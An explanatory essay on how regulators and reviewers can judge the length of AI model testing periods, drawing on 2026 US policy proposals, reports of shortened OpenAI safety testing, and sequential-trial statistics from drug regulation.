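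## Judging a testing period from outside

A regulator, board member or journalist often knows how long a developer tested a model but very little about the results. Governments and companies also tend to propose fixed periods, such as 30 or 90 days, which are easy to compare. But whether a period is too short depends on what it is for. Neither of the two periods under discussion in late 2026 is simply a test of whether a new model benefits its users.

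### Thirty days of government access

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, requires agencies to design a voluntary framework through which developers can give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count, using a classified benchmark of their ability to attack computer systems. The government also helps choose the "trusted partners" who get these models early, partly to strengthen the defenses of critical infrastructure. The framework does not address whether a model wastes its users' time.

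The order provides for up to 30 days of government access before the developer releases the model to other trusted partners, so two days would fit the wording. Press reports, such as one in The Next Web, describe a review before public release, but the partners may get the model well before the public does. The order sets no standard that a model must pass, and it rules out reading its section on this access as authority for compulsory licensing. If a developer reports that it took part, a reviewer learns that the government had access to the model, but not for how long or what it found.

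The number was partly a compromise. The Next Web reports that an earlier draft proposed 90 days of mandatory testing. Industry representatives had argued that the longer timeline would slow product releases, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* (2026).

Outsiders can't check how the framework operates. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the White House finalized it in August but had not published it by September. In October it was still unclear which models the framework covered and who had seen it, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026). In early November the administration declined to produce key documents, despite an agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI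 Testing Framework*.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges models against it, so nobody outside the agency can catch its mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centers act as independent assessors, because they don't depend on developers for money. This would take extra time, but a second opinion from an assessor with nothing to gain is probably worth more than a few more days of testing by the NSA.

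### Sixty to ninety days before a model helps build the next

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed the other period in November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation that includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and a limit on how fast AI can improve AI. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) quotes the limit in full. A developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models, and an agency could make that period much longer.

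The wait applies to the developer's own research, so the public could in principle have the model from the first day. The wait is meant to slow a feedback loop in which each model speeds up work on its successor, and Amodei compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. Whether 60 days is enough therefore depends on how much it would slow that loop.

Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months. The delay is limited because researchers would keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly weaker than the one being held back. Both estimates come from forecasting models built by the same group, the AI Futures Project, so they don't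 confirm each other.

Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day version. Gould and Bostock estimate its effect at 37 days if developers followed it throughout. Häggström (2026) considers the offer hopelessly inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. The dispute is about how dangerous the feedback loop is, and data on how well the new model serves its users would not settle it.

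### The 2025 reports of shorter testing

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) and articles in many other outlets summarized that investigation without confirming it.

GPT-4 had about six months of testing, while some testers had less than a week with o3. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes a current tester who called the change "reckless". The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* also reports complaints that OpenAI ran its most demanding misuse tests, which involve retraining a model to bring out dangerous abilities, only on older and weaker models, and that it ran tests on checkpoints, which are versions saved before training is complete.

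OpenAI replied that automation had made testing more efficient and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the released models. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company balanced speed and thoroughness well. OpenAI had faced a similar complaint in 2024, when it limited GPT-4o's testing to one week to meet a launch date. The Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week* quotes a company spokeswoman who denied that it had cut corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful for staff.

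The point about automation holds for some tests. If people check 200 answers a day for six months and find no harm, the rule of three puts the upper bound on the rate of harm at about 1 in 12,000. An automated test that also finds no harm in 100,000 independent trials can lower that bound to about 1 in 33,000 within a week, as long as the grader can recognize the harm. Six months would also be far too long for a model due to be replaced after ten weeks.

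But automation doesn't shorten every kind of test. According to the original report, as cited by Windows Central, testers found some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities only after two months. Skilled people need time to learn what a new model can do, and a few days of testing gives them very little. The complaint about checkpoints is also partly right, because results from an earlier version count in full only if you are certain that the final version is no worse.

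These reports describe OpenAI's practice in 2024 and 2025. For GPT-6.2 Astra, SecureBio got access 22 days before the public release. A reviewer judging the testing period of a model released this month needs that model's own dates.

### The case against fixed periods, and for them

Like the precision rules described earlier, a fixed period does not depend on the size of the lead. In the example with 100 million users, they would lose 22 million hours in total if a candidate with a lead of four minutes a week stayed in testing from day 7 to day 30. But a candidate that is almost level on day 30 needs more testing.

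A fixed period also fails to account for how many people the decision affects. A harm that occurs once in a million conversations would happen about 1,000 times a week in a product with a billion weekly conversations, but about once in two years in a specialist tool with 10,000. Thirty days of testing costs roughly the same in staff and computing for both, but is worth far more for the larger product.

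The best argument for a fixed testing period is that outsiders can verify it. Anscombe's rule depends on a horizon, a prior and a measure of benefit, and the developer knows more about all three than anyone else. A developer could roughly halve the lead required after one week by claiming that its model will last 10 weeks instead of 100, and a regulator would struggle to prove the claim was dishonest.

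Dates are harder to fake, but a developer can start the testing period with an early checkpoint or give evaluators too little computing power to do much. A rule that sets a fixed period therefore has to specify which version evaluators get, what access they have, and whether a major repair restarts the period.

Fixed testing periods can also help rivals keep a promise to each other. Suppose two developers have similar models almost ready. Three more weeks of testing would save each of them $50 million in expected damage, but a developer that releases while its rival is still testing takes $200 million of business from that rival.

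- If the rival tests, releasing at once brings a net gain of $150 million.
- If the rival releases at once, doing the same costs $50 million, while testing costs $200 million.

Each developer does better by releasing at once, whatever the other does, so both release and end up $50 million worse off than if both had tested. They would both benefit from a rule that bound them equally, and each could check the other's release date far more easily than the other's posterior.

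Developers describe their situation in similar terms. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said it "wouldn't actually help anyone" if the company stopped training models while competitors continued (Fortune, 2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warns of a race to the bottom driven by commercial incentives. A company has an interest in saying that it can't slow down alone, but the example shows that the problem can arise even between developers who would both prefer to test.

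A reasonable compromise is to test for a fixed minimum period and then decide based on the results. The minimum should be long enough for the slowest harm the tests can detect to appear, which may take days for one product and months for another.

### When a regulator should not refuse

Anscombe's model can help a regulator decide once it has the data. Jobjörnsson and Christensen consider a company that has finished a drug trial and submitted the results. The regulator can work out what share of the horizon the trial used and how strong the evidence is, then check whether that combination lies in the stopping region, where the best rule would end the trial.

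If it does, and the new drug is ahead, the regulator should not refuse it. If the regulator took over the trial and ran it as well as possible for the good of all patients, it would stop at once and give everyone the new drug, so a refusal would be worse for patients than approval.

If the evidence is too weak to stop the trial, the best course would be to continue it. But the regulator may have to approve or reject the drug on the existing evidence, and the argument doesn't settle which is right. The stopping boundary therefore gives a lower limit for the significance level. A regulator may accept weaker evidence than the boundary requires, but should not insist on stronger.

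Early on, the boundary is approximately a significance level equal to the share of the horizon used. Jobjörnsson and Christensen compare this level with the usual American requirement of two significant trials. If each trial is tested at a one-sided level of 2.5 percent, a drug with no effect has a 0.025 × 0.025 = 0.000625 chance of passing both.

| Case | Horizon (*N*) | Patients in the trial (*n*) | Level | Lead in standard errors |
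|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common disease | 100 million | 1,000 | 0.00001 | 4.26 |
| Rare disease | 100,000 | 100 | 0.001 | 3.09 |
| Two conventional trials | Any | Any | 0.000625 | 3.23 |

The best rule would continue the trial for the common disease at a p-value of 0.0001, even though that meets the conventional standard. For the rare disease, it would already have stopped the trial and given patients the drug at a p-value of 0.0008, which does not meet the standard.

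The conventional figure makes the two-trial requirement look stricter than it is. If two trials of equal size both just reach 1.96 standard errors, their pooled lead is only 2.77 standard errors, with a p-value of 0.0028, which is weaker evidence than the boundary requires even for the rare disease. Yet a drug that leads by 4 standard errors in one trial and 1.5 in the other fails the requirement, although its pooled lead is 3.9.

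The strict level for the common disease also depends on Anscombe's assumption that nobody outside the trial is waiting for the better treatment. Jobjörnsson and Christensen note that the original boundary would often be too conservative when many people are waiting. In their example, a one-year trial includes 1,000 patients while a million others receive the standard drug. If the horizon is ten years, the trial has used a tenth of the time but included only about one in 10,000 of the patients. Counting only trial patients gives a required lead of 3.7 standard errors, while Chernoff's boundary for waiting patients requires about 1.1.

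A reviewer of an AI model could easily make this mistake. In the example with 100 million users, 10,000 testers account for a tiny share of the 2.6 billion weeks of use, and a reviewer who used that share would require a lead of about 4.5 standard errors. The correct figure is about 1.5, because one of the 26 weeks has passed for everyone.

The argument against refusal covers only the average benefit, and it assumes that the regulator accepts the developer's data, horizon and prior. A regulator can still refuse a model that is clearly better on average if the tests leave too high a chance of rare, severe harm. Often it can also avoid a final yes or no by asking for another week of tests or allowing a limited first stage of release.

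### How severe the alternative is

Economists have reached a similar conclusion about fixed significance levels by a different method. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) looked for the significance threshold and trial size that minimize the expected loss from drug approval decisions in the United States. They considered conventional fixed-size trials and two errors, approving a drug that doesn't work and rejecting one that does. They weighted these errors using data on the harm each disease causes.

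The best threshold was 27.9 percent for pancreatic cancer, which had no effective treatment, and 1.2 percent for prostate cancer. The standard threshold of 2.5 percent was therefore much too strict for pancreatic cancer and somewhat too lenient for prostate cancer. *Optimising the Trade-Off Between Type I and Type II Errors* (2024), a review of this approach, makes the same contrast between an invariably fatal disease and high blood pressure, for which doctors have many drugs.

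Most AI upgrades are more like a new blood-pressure drug, because users already have a model that works. The case for early release is stronger when a model could do something valuable that earlier models couldn't.

The 27.9 percent is the chance that a drug with no effect would pass. The share of approved drugs that don't work also depends on what companies submit. Suppose 90 percent of drugs that work pass the trial. With a threshold of 27.9 percent, about 24 percent of approved drugs wouldn't work if half of all candidates did, but about 74 percent wouldn't if only one candidate in ten did. A lenient threshold can also lower the share of candidates that work, because it makes weak ones worth submitting.

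*Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023) shows how a regulator can allow for this. Let *C* be the cost of a trial to the company and *R* the profit from approval. A company that wants to make money runs the trial only if the chance of approval is at least *C*/*R*. If the regulator sets the threshold at

$$\tau = \frac{C}{4R},$$

the chance that a drug is useless and still gets approved is at most *C*/(4*R*). Dividing this by the chance of approval shows that at most a quarter of approved drugs will be useless. For a trial that costs $200 million, the threshold is 2.5 percent if approval is worth $2 billion and 0.25 percent if it is worth $20 billion. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024) extends the analysis to companies that dislike risk, and likewise suggests looser thresholds for less profitable drugs.

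Testing is a much weaker deterrent for an AI developer. The developer has already paid for training, and another week of tests might cost $2 million while the release is worth $1 billion. The formula would then set the threshold at 0.05 percent, compared with about 7 percent under Chernoff's boundary after one week. If the goal is average benefit, the 0.05 percent threshold is probably stricter than necessary, since an upgrade that makes no difference does little harm and users soon notice a bad one. The concern about weak candidates is more serious for harms that users can't see.

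### Why a developer stops too soon

Jobjörnsson and Christensen note that a public sponsor may want to maximize health while a company wants to maximize profit, and that health and profit rarely rise in exact proportion. An AI developer's goals can differ greatly from the public's even when its testing period looks almost normal.

In the earlier example of a rare harm, there was a 1 percent chance that a model had a fault affecting one use in 10,000. With 100,000 automated trials a week, the best time to stop was after about 79,000 clean trials. Suppose that, relative to its gain from the release, the developer would bear only a tenth of the damage, because most of it would fall on people who could never recover their losses in court. Suppose also that a week's delay would take away five times as large a share of the developer's gain as of users' gain, because a competitor is about to release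 a similar model.

| Whose losses count | Clean trials | Days of testing | Expected damage remaining, as a share of the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's | 79,000 | 5.5 | 0.4% |
| The developer's, with a tenth of the damage | 56,000 | 3.9 | 4% |
| The same, with delay five times as costly | 40,000 | 2.8 | 19% |

The developer tests for three days when it should test for five and a half, which leaves 50 times as much expected damage. An outsider who compared only the lengths of the two periods would see little wrong.

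A developer can also be biased towards testing for too long. It collects only part of the benefit that users get, so it would test for too long if it had to pay for all the damage. Regulators may do the same, because people blame them for harm from a product they approved but seldom for delaying its benefits. The direction of a developer's bias depends on how its share of the harm compares with its share of the benefit. Liability law, insurance and competition all affect these shares.

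The developer also chooses what to report. Suppose it runs five independent tests of a candidate that is no better than the current model, and publishes only the most favorable. The chance that at least one test reaches the 7.7 percent level is 33 percent. A Bayesian reviewer can ignore the developer's stopping rule but still has to account for the four unreported tests.

In September, Amodei conceded the general problem, writing of Anthropic's own reports that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). He wants evaluators inside each company with roughly the access an employee has, and Anthropic has started working with some. He also wants the government to be able to block dangerous releases. Lifland expects disputes over the government's decisions but still prefers this approach to trusting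 companies to weigh the public's interests against their own.

Developers often choose who tests a model, too, but an evaluation can be missing for reasons other than a developer avoiding scrutiny, so a reviewer should find out why before drawing a conclusion. The UK's AISI had no part in the pre-release tests of Claude Mythos 5.1, and in late September Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) reported that the institute would not get OpenAI's new models either. In October, The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) relayed a Telegraph report that the US administration had asked developers not to share unreleased models with the institute, and had since dropped the request.

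### Figures to request

A reviewer can learn most of what matters from a few figures:

- the start and end dates of each main test, the version tested, and any changes made to the model afterwards
- the expected number of users and weeks of use before the next model replaces this one
- the candidate's average advantage over the current model, with its standard error and the number of independent testers or groups of similar prompts behind it
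- the stopping boundary written down before testing, and the result each time the team looked at the data
- for each severe harm, the number of independent clean trials, and how often the same test caught the harm in a model known to have it
- the number of tests started, finished and published, and the name of any outside evaluator who asked for access and didn't get it
- the time the developer would need to notice a serious fault after release and withdraw the model, and the number of people the fault could affect by then
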